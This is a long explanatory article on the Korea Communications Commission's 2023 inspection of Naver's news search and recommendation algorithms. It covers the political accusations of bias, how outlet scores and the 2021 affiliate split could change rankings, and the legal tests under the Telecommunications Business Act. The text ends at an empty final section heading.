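# The Korea Communications Commission's 2023 inspection of Naver's news service and algorithm

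## Naver's news service and its algorithms before 2023

Naver is South Korea's largest internet portal, offering search, news, shopping, payments and other services. In July 2023 the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, began inspecting Naver's news service after politicians from the governing party alleged that the company manipulated its news search results against conservative outlets. The KCC turned the inspection into a formal investigation that September.

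The governing party in 2023 was President Yoon Suk-yeol's conservative People Power Party. Its main rival, the liberal Democratic Party, had governed under President Moon Jae-in from 2017 until May 2022. Both parties had quarrelled with the portals for years, usually over which stories readers saw first.

### How Koreans reach news through Naver

In its integrated report for 2023, Naver (2024) describes advertising, commerce and financial technology businesses that all depend on the country's leading search portal. News brings people to that portal, where they can search for it, scroll through a personalised feed, or subscribe to outlets whose editors choose what to show them. By September 2020, about 20.7 million users subscribed to an average of 5.8 outlets each, according to Buaeri in *Naver's 'Overall Ranking News' Disappears*.

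Most Korean adults get news through portals. In the Korea Press Foundation's yearly survey, the share who had used portal news in the past week peaked at 79.2% in 2021 and fell to 66.5% in 2025, Digital Today reported. These figures cover all portals, including Kakao's Daum, a smaller rival to Naver.

Reports of the KCC's investigation gave Naver alone a share of 66.7% "in news", but it is unclear what this number measures. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver News Algorithm Inspection Finds Potential Legal Violations* gives it without a source or definition, and Digital Policy Alert's *Announced KCC investigation into Naver* repeats it as a "market share", also without a source. It could be the proportion of people who get news from Naver or Naver's portion of all visits to news on portals, and the two can differ widely.

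The KCC's 66.7% figure may be the percentage of people who use Naver for news. A few years earlier, Kim's *South Korea*, a country profile for an international survey of news readers, gave 66% for Naver, 34% for Daum and 38% for news on YouTube. These add up to 138%, so they presumably count the people who use each service, many of whom use more than one. Only the similarity between the two Naver figures suggests that the KCC measured the same thing. The KCC's figure is very unlikely to be a share of influence across all media, because a government survey put the influence of all internet news together at 41.7% in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SNS Influence on Public Opinion Continues to Rise*. It is also different from Naver's share of web searches, which averaged 63.82% in the first months of 2026, according to Financial News' *Naver's search market share tops 80% after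 AI search boost* (2026). The 66.7% figure is good evidence that Naver is big, but it is not much use for more precise conclusions.

### Who gets in

Reports on the 2023 case often conflate three separate systems. The news partnership committee decides which outlets may appear on Naver. News search ranking orders the articles in a user's search results. News recommendation picks articles for a user who has not searched for anything.

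Naver and Daum set up the partnership committee in 2015. It admits outlets at different levels. A content partner's articles open inside the portal ("in-link"), while a search partner's articles appear only in search results and open on the outlet's own site ("out-link"). The newsstand partnership ranks between the two. The top level is very hard to reach. For the second half of 2019, the committee chose one content partner, five newsstand partners and 26 search partners, as Lee reported in *Naver and Kakao News Partnership*. The committee also gives out penalty points, and an outlet that collects too many can lose its contract.

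The committee has considerable power over Korean journalism. Digital News Report's *South Korea* credited it with a marked drop in tricks such as stuffing articles with popular search terms. It also faced persistent accusations of political bias, and it suspended its work in 2023. But it has no part in deciding how admitted newspapers rank in search results, which was the subject of the 2023 allegation against Naver.

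### How news search orders articles

A search engine first has to match the query to articles. Search engines generally check whether the query's words appear in the headline or only in the body, how often they appear, and how rare they are in other articles, because a rare word is a better clue to an article's subject than a common one. Naver lets users sort news results by relevance. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Seok-yeol Search Shows Ahn Cheol-soo and Yoo Seung-min* describes a May 2023 complaint by People Power Party leaders, who had searched for the president's name with results sorted this way.

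Thousands of articles may match a famous name equally well, so ranking them requires other signals, such as freshness. Naver discloses 16 factors in its news algorithms, according to *"Latest News" Eating Away at the Vitality of the Press*, a column in The Asia Business Daily. One gives newer articles a higher value, another does the same for newer clusters (groups of articles about the same event), and a third uses clicks to raise articles that are currently gaining readers. The column does not make clear which factors apply to search and which to recommendation, and the two may use different lists.

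According to the column, ranking articles by freshness puts original reporting at a disadvantage. If one newspaper breaks a story at 9 a.m. and ten others rewrite it by noon, the rewrites rank above the original on freshness alone. They would rank higher overall only if no other signal offset their freshness, and the outlet score might do so.

The outlet score is the part of an article's ranking that depends on who published it. Naver adopted a "page rank" algorithm for this after its first outside review, as The Asia Business Daily's *'News Algorithm' Standing at the Heart of Politics* reports. PageRank is the method that Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, devised in the 1990s to rank web pages. It treats each link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves score well. With N pages in all, the score of page A is:

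score(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of score(T)/L(T) over every page T that links to A

L(T) is the number of outgoing links from page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The first term gives every page a small minimum score. The second term passes along most of each linking page's score, split evenly among the pages it links to. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts with equal values and recalculates until they stop changing.

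In an example with three outlets, A links only to C, B links only to A, and C links to both A and B. Each starts with a score of 0.33. After one round, A has 0.48, B has 0.19 and C still has 0.33. The scores settle at about 0.40 for A, 0.39 for C and 0.21 for B. B and C have one incoming link each, but C's final score is nearly twice B's because C's link comes from A, which has a high score and links to no other outlet. B's link comes from C, whose contribution is split equally between A and B.

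A score of this type favours established outlets, because other sites have had years to link to them, and it benefits all their articles regardless of quality. The score also depends on whether affiliates, such as a newspaper and its sister magazine, count as separate outlets or as one outlet with pooled links. Naver changed its treatment of affiliates in 2021, and the accusations of 2023 grew out of that change. The newspaper's account omits which links Naver counts and how it adapted the formula, so it is unclear how closely the company follows the textbook method.

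The weights are missing too. At a National Assembly hearing in May 2021, the lawyer Kim Jin-wook objected that the portals had named their technologies without disclosing the detailed logic or the weighting factors, as Kang reported in *Naver and Kakao Respond to News Bias Criticism*. Without the weights, an outsider who knows the list of signals cannot tell whether changing the outlet score would reorder only articles that were nearly tied or could replace one newspaper's articles on the first page with another's.

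### From editors to automatic recommendation

Until the late 2010s, Naver's staff chose the news on its main page. In October 2017 its chief executive, Han Seong-sook, apologised for the rigging of a news article unfavourable to the K League, which runs professional football. At that year's parliamentary audit, members of the Liberty Korea Party, a forerunner of the People Power Party, berated Naver's founder over biased editing. In April 2018 a political blogger known as Druking was accused of using a computer program to manipulate opinion in the comments under news articles. In May Han promised to stop curating news on the main page, let outlets arrange their own stories, and invite outside experts to review the algorithms.

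The automatic replacement is AiRS, a recommendation system. One newspaper column dates its start to 2017 and another, in The Asia Business Daily, to September 2018; these are probably stages of one rollout. By April 2019, AiRS was choosing articles for "MY News", the personalised feed on Naver's mobile service.

A Naver official quoted by Kang, in *Naver to Verify News Algorithm Amid 'Fairness Controversy'*, said that AiRS learns from what users read and does not classify outlets by political leaning. Such systems commonly compare readers. If two people have opened many of the same articles and one of them opens a new one, the system offers it to the other, without anyone having to label the article or judge its worth.

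According to Naver, the automatic system delivered about 20,000 articles to users, up from 200 before the reorganisation, and the number of articles with more than 100,000 views fell by 24%. This suggests that the change spread readers' attention across more articles.

Naver then cited automation in response to charges of bias, but it overstated what automation could guarantee. A system that does not take political leaning into account can still favour one side. If conservative newspapers publish more or draw more clicks, a program that learns from clicks will recommend more of them. In early 2021 a media outlet reported that Naver's recommendations centred on conservative media. Two years later, the People Power Party made the opposite charge about Naver's search results. Both could be right, since search ranking and recommendation are different programs, and the party complained after Naver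 had changed how it scored outlets.

### The first review committee

The experts whom Han had promised to invite reported on 29 November 2018, so some later accounts are wrong to date this first committee to 2019. *'Naver's news algorithm fair, transparent'* (Baek, 2018) describes eleven members from computer science, information science and communication, who spent six months on three services: news search, news recommendation, and the separate recommendation of entertainment and sports stories.

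The chairman, Myaeng Sung-hyon of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, said that the algorithm displayed articles automatically, that its structure made it impossible for administrators to intervene, and that Naver kept logs of decisions in its news section. Another member, Kim Yong-chan of Yonsei University, agreed that Naver ran the system in an orderly way but said the algorithm did not completely stop administrators from intervening in news editing.

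These two statements conflict, and Kim's seems safer because people write the program and can rewrite it. The committee was mostly answering a question left over from the football scandal, whether staff could manually move a story. Even a clear answer to that question does little to settle whether the algorithm itself favoured some outlets.

The committee's recommendations are less clear than its findings. Choi Jae-ho, the Naver director in charge of AiRS, told the May 2021 hearing that the company had explained the relevant source code to the committee and that its current method included an approach the committee had suggested. Naver adopted PageRank after this review, so that may be the approach Choi meant, though the link is a guess.

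### The disputes of 2020

In September 2020, less than two years after the report that cleared Naver, the press caught Yoon Young-chan, a Democratic Party lawmaker, in an exchange of messages that called for summoning Kakao over the placement of news on its main page. The incident renewed suspicion of every portal, including Naver. The People Power Party, then in opposition, called the incident government pressure.

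Later that month, suspicion turned to Naver itself. Naver's mobile search page shows a row of tabs for news, images, shopping and so on. Kim Geun-sik, a professor and local People Power Party chairman, noticed that the news tab came first for most politicians but far down the row, after shopping, for Choo Mi-ae, the justice minister in Moon's government. Naver also normally brings up the Korean results when a user types a Korean name with the keyboard set to English, but it did not do so for Choo.

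Naver apologised and gave a technical explanation, which Lee sets out in *Are Naver Search Results Different Only for 'Choo Miae'?*. Once a search term draws enough queries and clicks, the system orders the tabs by what people click. Users who copy and paste a name often copy an invisible space with it, and Naver is supposed to combine the clicks for the name with and without the space. Because of an error, it counted only the clicks for the version with the space, a small and unrepresentative sample. The company said that the same fault had affected other politicians, celebrities and ordinary nouns, and that it finished the repair early on 20 September. The keyboard problem arose because Choo's name typed in English mode comes out as "cnaldo", a nickname for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, so the system prompted users to choose between the two.

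Kim remained doubtful, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Choo search manipulation suspicion' Kim Geun-sik, on Naver's explanation*. Naver's account is plausible and quite specific, and a fault that also affected common nouns would have been a poor way to protect one minister. But the evidence for that account came from Naver. The error affected the order of tabs, not the ranking of articles under the news tab.

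On 6 October the Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, fined Naver 26.7 billion won for altering search algorithms to favour its own shopping and video services. Naver denied manipulating the shopping results. The case did not concern news, but people who suspected Naver of biasing its rankings could now cite a regulator's finding, at least about shopping. On 14 October People Power Party lawmakers went to Naver's headquarters to protest. Lee reported in *People Power Party Visits Naver to Protest* that people in the industry saw a double standard, since the party had just condemned the message about Kakao as pressure on a portal.

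On 23 October Naver shut down its overall list of most-viewed news, which had ranked articles from all outlets together by subject. It replaced this with separate lists for each outlet and gave 71 outlets an equal chance of showing their top story, as Buaeri reported in *Naver, Plagued by News Intervention Controversy, Finally Abolishes 'Most Viewed News'*. Naver said readers now relied on subscriptions and personal recommendations, while the press saw the change as a retreat from controversy. Both explanations may be true, but the lawmakers' visit cannot have prompted the change, because Naver had announced it a month earlier.

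### The second review committee

As complaints continued, Naver launched a second committee, of 13 experts, on 23 August 2021. Its brief was more technical than the first committee's, which concerned intervention. The members were to check whether the formulas, data processing and modelling behind search and recommendation were appropriate, and to publish a report within the year, according to Buaeri's *Naver Launches 'Review Committee' to Verify News Algorithm*.

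The committee's work seems to have continued into 2022. *Naver Launches 3rd News Algorithm Review Committee*, a mid-2023 article in The Asia Business Daily, dates the work to the previous year and says it covered the algorithms from a journalistic point of view, their neutrality, and how Naver built and evaluated them. In response, Naver gave in-depth articles more prominence in its recommendations and announced plans for indicators to increase diversity. Those steps hint at what the committee asked for, but they concern recommendations, so we can infer little from them about what its members thought of the outlet score in search.

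In June 2021 the Democratic Party, then in government, took up a plan to end news editing by portals altogether, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Democratic Party to Officially Promote the End of News Editing*. In May 2022, as the rival party prepared to take office, Yoon's transition committee sought closer scrutiny of the news algorithms of Naver, Kakao and YouTube, according to MLex's *South Korean committee aims to scrutinize Naver, Kakao, YouTube over news algorithms* (2022).

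## The allegation of manipulation and the July 2023 inspection

The People Power Party opened its 2023 campaign against Naver with a complaint about the company's online marketplace, Smart Store. On 28 March Lee Cheol-gyu, the party's secretary general, accused Naver of defrauding the public, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Naver faces growing regulation pressure for its market dominance* (2023). A week earlier the Fair Trade Commission had fined another company 140 million won over fake customer reviews on Smart Store. Lee objected that Naver had escaped punishment and called for changes in the law.

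Lee could point to a December 2022 ruling in which the Seoul High Court rejected Naver's challenge to the Fair Trade Commission's 2020 decision on shopping search. The court found that Naver had placed Smart Store products at the top of its results and pushed rivals' products down. Maeil Business Newspaper thought it notable that Lee attacked only Naver, since politicians had usually named it together with Kakao.

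By April the argument had spread to news. A column in The Asia Business Daily, *Ruling Party's 'Moderate' Portal Regulation Could Trigger a 'Balloon Effect'*, said that Naver's power extended from shopping to public opinion, and noted criticism of new contract terms that kept publishers from linking readers to their own sites. Liberal and conservative newspapers had equal reason to dislike those terms, but the complaint became partisan in May.

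### A search for the president's name

On 9 May, the eve of President Yoon's first anniversary in office, Park Dae-chul, who chaired the party's policy committee, told colleagues that he had searched Naver for the president's name and sorted the articles by relevance. The Asia Business Daily reported that the first result was an article in Hankyoreh, a liberal daily, attacking Yoon's "prosecution politics". Next came news from Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, and then a critical article in Kyunghyang Shinmun that opened with remarks by Ahn Cheol-soo.

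Lee Cheol-gyu argued that a search for the president should bring up the president's statements and the day's schedule. He said that results full of critics such as Ahn Cheol-soo and Yoo Seung-min, both prominent conservatives, were impossible without manipulation.

This is a weak argument. Lee treated "relevant to Yoon" as if it meant "from Yoon's office", but a search engine that matches words will count an attack on Yoon as an article about him. Conservative criticism of a conservative president also makes news, so there would have been plenty of such articles. Results sorted partly by freshness can also look different an hour later.

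Park did not compare the results with everything that outlets had published, as a fair test would. If, hypothetically, 70% of the articles naming Yoon that day were critical, a politically neutral ranking would be expected to put about seven critical articles in the first ten results. Ten out of ten would be worth looking into.

The Blue Roof's *Conservatives Attack News Portal Sites*, a commentary on the May complaints, described the party's talk of anti-competitive behaviour as cover for partisan aims. It cited the parliamentary election due within a year and earlier conservative attacks on the broadcasters MBC and TBS, and it attributed the bad coverage to Yoon's unpopularity. Its reading of the motive seems fair, but the party could still have been right about the ranking, and the commentary did not count articles either.

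Lee also said that Naver had designed the algorithm to produce these results, but did not say which part of it produced them. Within two months, the party had identified a specific part that it suspected.

### The charge about outlet scores

The new allegation concerned the outlet score in news search. The party said Naver changed the score's criteria in 2021, and that MBC then rose in the outlet rankings while Chosun Ilbo fell. MBC is a public broadcaster that the party regards as left-leaning, and Chosun Ilbo is a leading conservative daily.

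The Asia Business Daily attributes the charge to the party's spokesperson on "the National Assembly's Korea Communications Commission". The KCC is not part of the Assembly, so this is probably a mistranslation, and the accuser was probably the party's lead member on the committee that oversees broadcasting. The newspaper gives the direction of the two moves but not the ranks before and after, so the size of the moves is unclear. It also omits the document the ranks came from and the number of outlets on the list.

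The allegation also varied. In one version, Naver had adjusted its search ranking to put news from certain terrestrial broadcasters first. In another, it had used its algorithm review committee to apply "popularity indicators" artificially, making some outlets more prominent and others less. These indicators are probably the outlet score under another name. Both versions could be true, but they would require different evidence. A preference for broadcasters would show up across several channels, including any that the party did not consider left-leaning, while misuse of the committee would show up in the committee's records.

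### What the 2021 change could do by itself

Before 2021, Naver grouped affiliated outlets under one brand when it calculated their scores, so it would have scored a newspaper, its television channel and its magazine together. Afterwards, it scored each outlet separately.

In this example with invented numbers, each outlet earns points from the links it attracts, and before the change Naver added up the points within a group. (The real method, an adaptation of PageRank, also accounts for where each link comes from.) A conservative newspaper earns 50 points, its television channel 25 and its magazine 15. A liberal newspaper earns 45 and its magazine 25. A broadcaster with no affiliates earns 60.

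| Outlet (invented) | Score when pooled | Rank | Score when separate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative newspaper | 90 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Liberal newspaper | 70 | 2 | 45 | 3 |
| Broadcaster | 60 | 3 | 60 | 1 |

The broadcaster rises from last to first and the conservative newspaper falls below it, although the broadcaster gains no links and the newspaper loses none. The liberal newspaper also falls, but quoting only the other two rows would make it look as if Naver had promoted a broadcaster at the expense of a conservative newspaper. The party's charge, as reported, also rested on two outlets.

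The change need not hurt large groups, however. When a group shares one score, a designer would normally ignore a link from its television channel to its newspaper, because the brand is linking to itself. Once Naver scores the two outlets separately, that link can raise the newspaper's score. If such links were worth 15 points to the conservative newspaper, its separate score would be 65, and it would stay ahead of the broadcaster. The actual effect depends on details that Naver has not disclosed.

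A change in the order of outlets may also leave search results as they were. Suppose that an article's total is its points for matching the query and being fresh, plus the outlet score multiplied by a weight, w. The conservative newspaper's article has 80 points before the outlet score comes in, and the broadcaster's has 74. After the split, the totals are:

newspaper: 80 + 50w

broadcaster: 74 + 60w

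The broadcaster's article comes first only if w is greater than 0.6. With a weight of 0.1, the newspaper's article still comes first, by 85 to 80, although its outlet now ranks lower. So even a complete list of outlet ranks, which the public accounts lack, would not show what readers saw.

### From changed ranks to political intent

If the split alone caused the changes in ranking, outlets that had relied on strong affiliates should have fallen regardless of their politics, and conservative outlets without affiliates should have held their place or risen. Checking this would require the full list of outlets before and after the change, and a list of those Naver had pooled.

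Chosun Ilbo's move fits the innocent explanation reasonably well, because the newspaper has sister outlets, including the channel TV Chosun. MBC's move is harder to explain this way. MBC has regional stations under its own name, and if Naver had pooled them with the main broadcaster, the split should have lowered MBC too. Without the list, the two reported moves are weak evidence for either side.

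None of this rules out manipulation. A company can choose a neutral-looking rule because it knows whom the rule will hurt, and anyone with the data could have predicted how the split would affect Chosun Ilbo. Showing intent would require evidence of how Naver made the decision. The most direct evidence would be internal messages that discussed particular outlets or their politics. Splitting conservative groups while leaving comparable liberal ones together would also suggest intent.

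Records of tests would also help, since search companies commonly try several versions of a change before adopting one. If Naver compared pooling, splitting and some compromise, and splitting gave users the best results, the choice needs no political explanation. If splitting did worst, managers would need to explain why they chose it anyway. The chairman of the first review committee said in 2018 that Naver kept logs of decisions in its news section, so an investigator could have started with those.

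The Asia Business Daily says that Naver introduced the split after the second review committee in 2021. But that committee, which Buaeri says was chaired by Ko Young-jung of Sungkyunkwan University, started only in late August 2021 and seems to have worked into 2022, so "after" may mean after it began or after it gave some interim advice. If Naver had settled on the split before August, the committee cannot have been the reason for it. If the committee recommended the split in writing, anyone alleging political pressure would have to explain how that pressure influenced 13 outside experts, or why they would have gone along with it.

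The Fair Trade Commission's 2020 case against Naver rested on more specific evidence. Joo's *Naver Prioritizes 'Own Shopping and Videos' via Artificial Search Algorithm* reports that the regulator found a weighting of 1.5 in favour of Naver's own services and less favourable criteria for competitors. The regulator linked these to a rise in Naver's share of the shopping market from 12.7% to 26.2% in three years. The public case about news also cited an adjustment, the 2021 split, and an outlet that had supposedly gained from it, but did not quantify the effect.

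Evidence of that kind does not always settle a case. In November 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea ruled on a fine over a reworked video search algorithm, in *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025). The judgment does not name the company, but the facts closely match the video part of the Naver case. The court set aside the part of the earlier ruling that had gone against the company, sent that part back to the Seoul High Court, and dismissed the Fair Trade Commission's appeal.

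### The claim about the Moon government

The People Power Party also suggested that President Moon's administration had pressed Naver to make the change. According to The Asia Business Daily, the party based this suspicion on the changes in outlets' rankings. Changes for two outlets are weak evidence of government pressure, and the party's case rests mostly on how the portals and Moon's Democratic Party had dealt with each other over the preceding year or so.

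The People Power Party had made a similar argument in September 2020 about Democratic lawmaker Yoon Young-chan's message on summoning Kakao. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of Public Opinion Manipulation Through Portals Is Being Confirmed*, its lawmaker Park Sung-joong said that only someone with practice would write in that tone, and that Yoon had probably had some success before. Park was guessing from the wording of one message, which concerned Kakao rather than Naver.

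Portals faced plenty of open pressure in 2021. Heo's *Ahead of the Presidential Election, Ruling Party Promotes 'Media Reform'* described a bill from the Democratic lawmaker Kim Nam-guk that would have made portals disclose the components of their article-ranking algorithms. Ahn Cheol-soo said the bill reminded him of the reporting guidelines of Chun Doo-hwan, the military ruler of the 1980s. In June the Democratic Party took up its plan to end news editing by portals.

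Naver was also answering the opposite complaint, that its recommendations favoured conservative media, and in March 2021 it announced a new outside review. Kang reported that the review would examine AiRS, the recommendation system. The later split of affiliates affected search, which is a reason to doubt that it was a concession to those critics.

Naver's managers probably noticed what the governing party wanted that year. But the party's known demands were for disclosure and an end to editing, and neither required Naver to score a newspaper separately from its television channel. Politics could also have influenced a partly technical decision without a secret order, because a company that expects trouble from politicians may choose, from several defensible designs, the one likely to annoy them least. Such influence would be hard to prove, and the same possibility would apply just as much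 to anything Naver did under Yoon.

### Naver's answer and the third review committee

Naver disputed the charge of manipulation. The Asia Business Daily presents Naver's rebuttal alongside a history that amounts to a defence of the company. By this account, Naver adopted PageRank after the first outside review and split the affiliates after the second, and both changes resulted from expert scrutiny.

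The accusers also pointed to this history. They said Naver had used the review committee to apply the popularity indicators artificially. The experts' involvement therefore does little to settle the allegation. It matters more what they recommended and whether Naver went beyond it. Naver could have answered a good part of the charge by publishing the second committee's advice on affiliates with the full list of ranks.

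On 30 June 2023 Naver launched its third algorithm review committee. Bodies including the Korean Artificial Intelligence Society and the AI fairness research centre at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) nominated its six members. The members elected Yoo Chang-dong, a professor of electrical engineering at KAIST, as chairman.

The Asia Business Daily saw the launch as a quick response to a serious threat, while Naver presented it as part of a regular programme of outside reviews. Both accounts may be partly right, since collecting nominations from several academic bodies takes time, and Naver had been under attack over its search results since at least early May.

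The committee's remit was a poor match for the allegation. It covered AiRS and news search, but its listed topics were greater depth and diversity in recommendations and new recommendation models. Yoo said the members would also check whether Naver had carried out earlier committees' proposals, according to The Asia Business Daily. That check could have covered the split of affiliates if the second committee had proposed it. The announced remit did not cover contacts with the Moon government. Naver promised results within the year, but the committee does not appear to have published any findings.

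### The KCC steps in

On Saturday 1 July, the day after the committee's launch, the KCC announced an emergency check of the claim that Naver had deliberately manipulated its news search ranking. It planned to examine whether the algorithm broke the Telecommunications Business Act by harming fair competition or users' interests, and expected to start within about a week, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Algorithm Manipulation Suspicion"... Korea Communications Commission Launches Emergency Investigation into Naver*.

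In a second announcement on Sunday, the KCC said it would inspect Naver on site for prohibited acts connected with artificial intervention in news search, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCC Conducts Inspection of Naver News Algorithm Manipulation*. The KCC cited provisions that bar unreasonable or discriminatory conditions on businesses that use telecommunications services to provide their own services, in this case news outlets. If the inspection found violations, the KCC would move to a fact-finding investigation, which could lead to fines and criminal charges.

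The inspection was about search, but coverage of the announcement confused this with news recommendation. The Asia Business Daily's *KCC Conducts Inspection on Naver News 'Artificial Algorithm Intervention'* described an algorithm that recommends news according to what users read, which is AiRS, a different program from the one under inspection.

The stated scope was also narrower than the political charge. The KCC proposed to find out whether Naver had treated outlets unfairly, which it could in principle do without learning why Naver split the affiliates or who had asked for it. In a Facebook post on 2 July, Park Dae-chul demanded an inquiry into outside pressure and the manipulation of weights, with a criminal investigation if necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Opposition Policy Committee Chair*, whose headline wrongly places him in the opposition. He called the inspection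 better late than never and said it would help erase the disgrace of the previous government's KCC, which he described as a tool for controlling broadcasters.

The opposition made the same accusation against the government, calling the inspection media control and intimidation. It had some grounds for this. The governing party had been attacking Naver for three months, and the KCC acted on the party's allegation over a weekend. The KCC also said on 2 July, before its inspectors had looked at anything, that it would use the affair to punish portals whose illegal acts distorted the media market. But it is reasonable for a regulator to examine Naver's influence over what Koreans read, and the Democratic Party had tried to force the portals to open up their algorithms two years earlier. The inspection continued through the summer, and in September the KCC announced that Naver might have broken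 the law.

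## The formal investigation from September 2023 and its course since

On 25 September 2023 the KCC turned its inspection of Naver into a fact-finding investigation. The inspection had begun on 5 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *KCC investigation into Naver over allegedly violating the Telecommunications Business Act*. The KCC announced that its inspectors had found signs of three violations of the Telecommunications Business Act: unfair discrimination against certain users, unreasonable conditions or restrictions, and failure to give notice of important matters.

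According to the Asia Business Daily, the KCC considered that artificially intervening in search results or providing discriminatory service to media outlets would break the law. But the reports do not link any of the three suspicions to a particular act by Naver. The "important matters" could be the 2021 change to outlet scores or something in publishers' contracts. The KCC was also still speaking of possibilities, and Lee (2023), in *Naver faces probe by South Korean communications watchdog over news service conduct*, described the July checks as indicating "potential malpractices".

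### What the Act forbids

Article 50 of the Act lists the prohibited acts. An act violates the article only if it fits an item on the list and harms, or is likely to harm, fair competition or users' interests. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) English text of the *Telecommunications Business Act*, as amended to December 2018, three items could matter here.

Item 1 covers unfair or discriminatory conditions on the supply of equipment, interconnection, wholesale services, information and the like. It suits telephone companies that need each other's networks but fits news rankings poorly. Item 5 covers providing a service in a way that substantially undermines users' interests. Item 5-2 covers failing to tell users about important matters, such as charges, discounts and contract terms.

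Article 42 of the enforcement decree sets out the types of prohibited act in an appendix and lets the KCC publish more detailed standards for particular fields. The KCC's first two suspicions probably rest on that appendix. In July it had cited a ban on unreasonable or discriminatory conditions for businesses that use a telecommunications service to provide their own, wording that does not appear in Article 50 itself.

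The third suspicion closely follows item 5-2. It may have been the easiest to prove, since the KCC would not have had to compare outlets' rankings or examine motives. However, the examples in item 5-2 all concern prices and contracts. The words "such as" leave the list open, but a court would still have to accept that a formula's treatment of affiliated outlets is the same kind of thing as a service charge.

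### Powers and penalties

Article 51 lets the KCC send officials into a company's offices to examine its books and data. They can order the company to hand over material, and can take custody of it if they expect someone to hide or destroy it. The KCC must normally give at least seven days' notice of the period, reasons and content of an investigation. Naver therefore probably knew about this investigation by about 18 September, unless the KCC relied on the exceptions for emergencies and for cases where evidence is at risk.

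These powers mattered because Naver held nearly all the evidence. By July 2023 the Act also had Article 51-2, which applies to companies that withhold material. KLRI (2023) lists it as covering repeat orders for that material and charges to compel compliance.

If the KCC finds a violation, Article 52 lets it order a company to stop the violation, disclose information about its service, change its terms, improve its procedures or announce publicly that it has received an order. The KCC must first tell the company which measures it plans and hear its response, and for several of them it must also consult the science minister. Naver has closely guarded its algorithm's weights, so an order to disclose might have troubled it more than a fine.

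A corrective order also makes it easier to sue. Under Article 55, a person who lost money through the prohibited act can claim compensation, and the company avoids liability only if it proves that it was neither malicious nor negligent. An outlet whose ranking in the results had fallen could have claimed under this article, but it would still have had to show a loss.

Reports in July put the maximum fine at 3% of revenue, and reports in September put it at 1% of related revenue. The higher figure matches the general limit in Article 53 of the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of turnover and leaves the decree to define which turnover counts. Article 53 contains no 1% limit, but Article 46 of the decree covers the fines for particular violations, according to the contents list in KLRI's *Enforcement Decree of the Telecommunications Business Act*. Most likely the KCC quoted the general limit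 in July, before it had settled on any violation, and in September quoted a lower limit for the violations it suspected. The KCC or the newspaper could also have made a mistake.

*숫자로 보는 2023년 ICT·과학* (이, 2023) gives Naver's total revenue in 2022 as 8.22 trillion won. One per cent of that is about 82 billion won and 3% is about 247 billion, but the fine could be smaller because the September figure covered only revenue related to the violation. Readers pay nothing to search for news, so the KCC would have had to decide how much advertising income to attribute to news search. If a company has no relevant turnover, or calculating it is impracticable, Article 53 caps the fine at 1 billion won.

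The Act also sets a criminal fine of up to 300 million won for prohibited acts. The Supreme Court (대법원) set out this fine and the 3% limit in *2020두50348 시정명령등처분취소청구의소* (2023), its judgment on an earlier KCC case against Facebook.

### Are news outlets "users"?

Under Article 2, a user is someone who makes a contract with a telecommunications business to receive its services. The Act defines those services as carrying other people's communications or supplying equipment for that purpose.

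An outlet in Naver's partnership scheme has a contract with Naver and arguably receives a service, since Naver carries its articles to readers. Naver could answer that the outlet is a supplier and that the real users are the readers. Both descriptions are accurate, and the definition does not specify how to treat a business that is both supplier and customer. The provision that the KCC cited in July, about businesses that use one service to provide another, fits outlets better, which suggests that the KCC had noticed the problem.

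Readers fit the term "user" more naturally, but a charge of discrimination against them is harder to make. As far as is known, Naver's search ranking did not give conservative readers a worse service than liberal ones. A reader who searches without an account may not even have the kind of contract that the definition of "user" requires.

If outlets do count, the KCC would still have to say what makes a ranking discriminatory. An unequal result cannot be enough, because every ranking places some outlets below others and no search engine could operate under that standard. The KCC would need to show that Naver treated an outlet worse than a comparable one without good reason.

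The 2021 split of affiliates makes that difficult because it was a general rule, which on its face treats everyone alike. The Act may not cover a neutral rule chosen to hurt particular outlets, so the KCC would have had a much stronger case if Naver had exempted some groups.

Item 5 also requires substantial harm. If a newspaper received 10,000 visits a day from news search and the change reduced that to 9,800, few judges would call the 2% loss substantial. A fall to 4,000 would be more likely to qualify. The KCC has not published such figures for any outlet.

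### The Facebook ruling

Three months into the investigation, on 21 December 2023, the KCC lost its case against Facebook. Facebook had been preparing to negotiate with South Korean network operators over the cost of carrying its traffic. To strengthen its bargaining position, it moved some SK Telecom users' connections from a data centre in South Korea to Hong Kong in December 2016, and sent some of LG Uplus's mobile traffic through foreign networks in February 2017, without warning anyone. The new routes became congested, so Facebook loaded slowly and videos did not play properly.

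In March 2018 the KCC fined the company 396 million won and ordered corrective measures. The KCC relied on a clause in the decree's appendix against restricting or suspending the use of a service without good reason. The Seoul High Court cancelled the sanctions in 2020. The court agreed that the rerouting was a restriction, but did not think it had substantially harmed users' interests.

The Supreme Court also ruled against the KCC, but on the different ground that there had been no restriction at all. The judges held that rules imposing penalties must be read strictly, and they relied on the ordinary dictionary meaning of "restriction". They concluded that a restriction must prevent use or come close to preventing it, so delay and inconvenience do not qualify. They noted that a neighbouring clause lists "delay" and "restrict" separately, and that the legislature did not require large online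 services to keep their connections stable until 2020. Before then, there may have been no legal basis for punishing a change of route.

This weakened part of the Naver case. If a video that will not play properly does not amount to a restriction, a lower ranking hardly can, since a reader who scrolls down to an article in eighth place can open it as easily as one in third. The KCC would have had to rely on "unreasonable conditions" instead, and it is hard to say what condition a ranking formula imposes on an outlet.

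The discrimination charge still stood, because a company can discriminate between users without blocking any of them. The court criticised some of the High Court's reasoning but upheld the result without deciding how serious the harm must be. But the demand for a strict reading would apply equally to "user", "discrimination" and "important matters", and the KCC needed a fairly broad interpretation of each.

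Facebook also acted deliberately, for its own commercial advantage, and the KCC still lost. So even if an internal message had shown that Naver changed its ranking for political reasons, the KCC could not have imposed a sanction unless the change also fell under one of the listed prohibitions. The political argument of 2023 was mostly about Naver's motives, which are only part of the test under the Act.

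### Naver's redesign and the end of its support for SNU FactCheck

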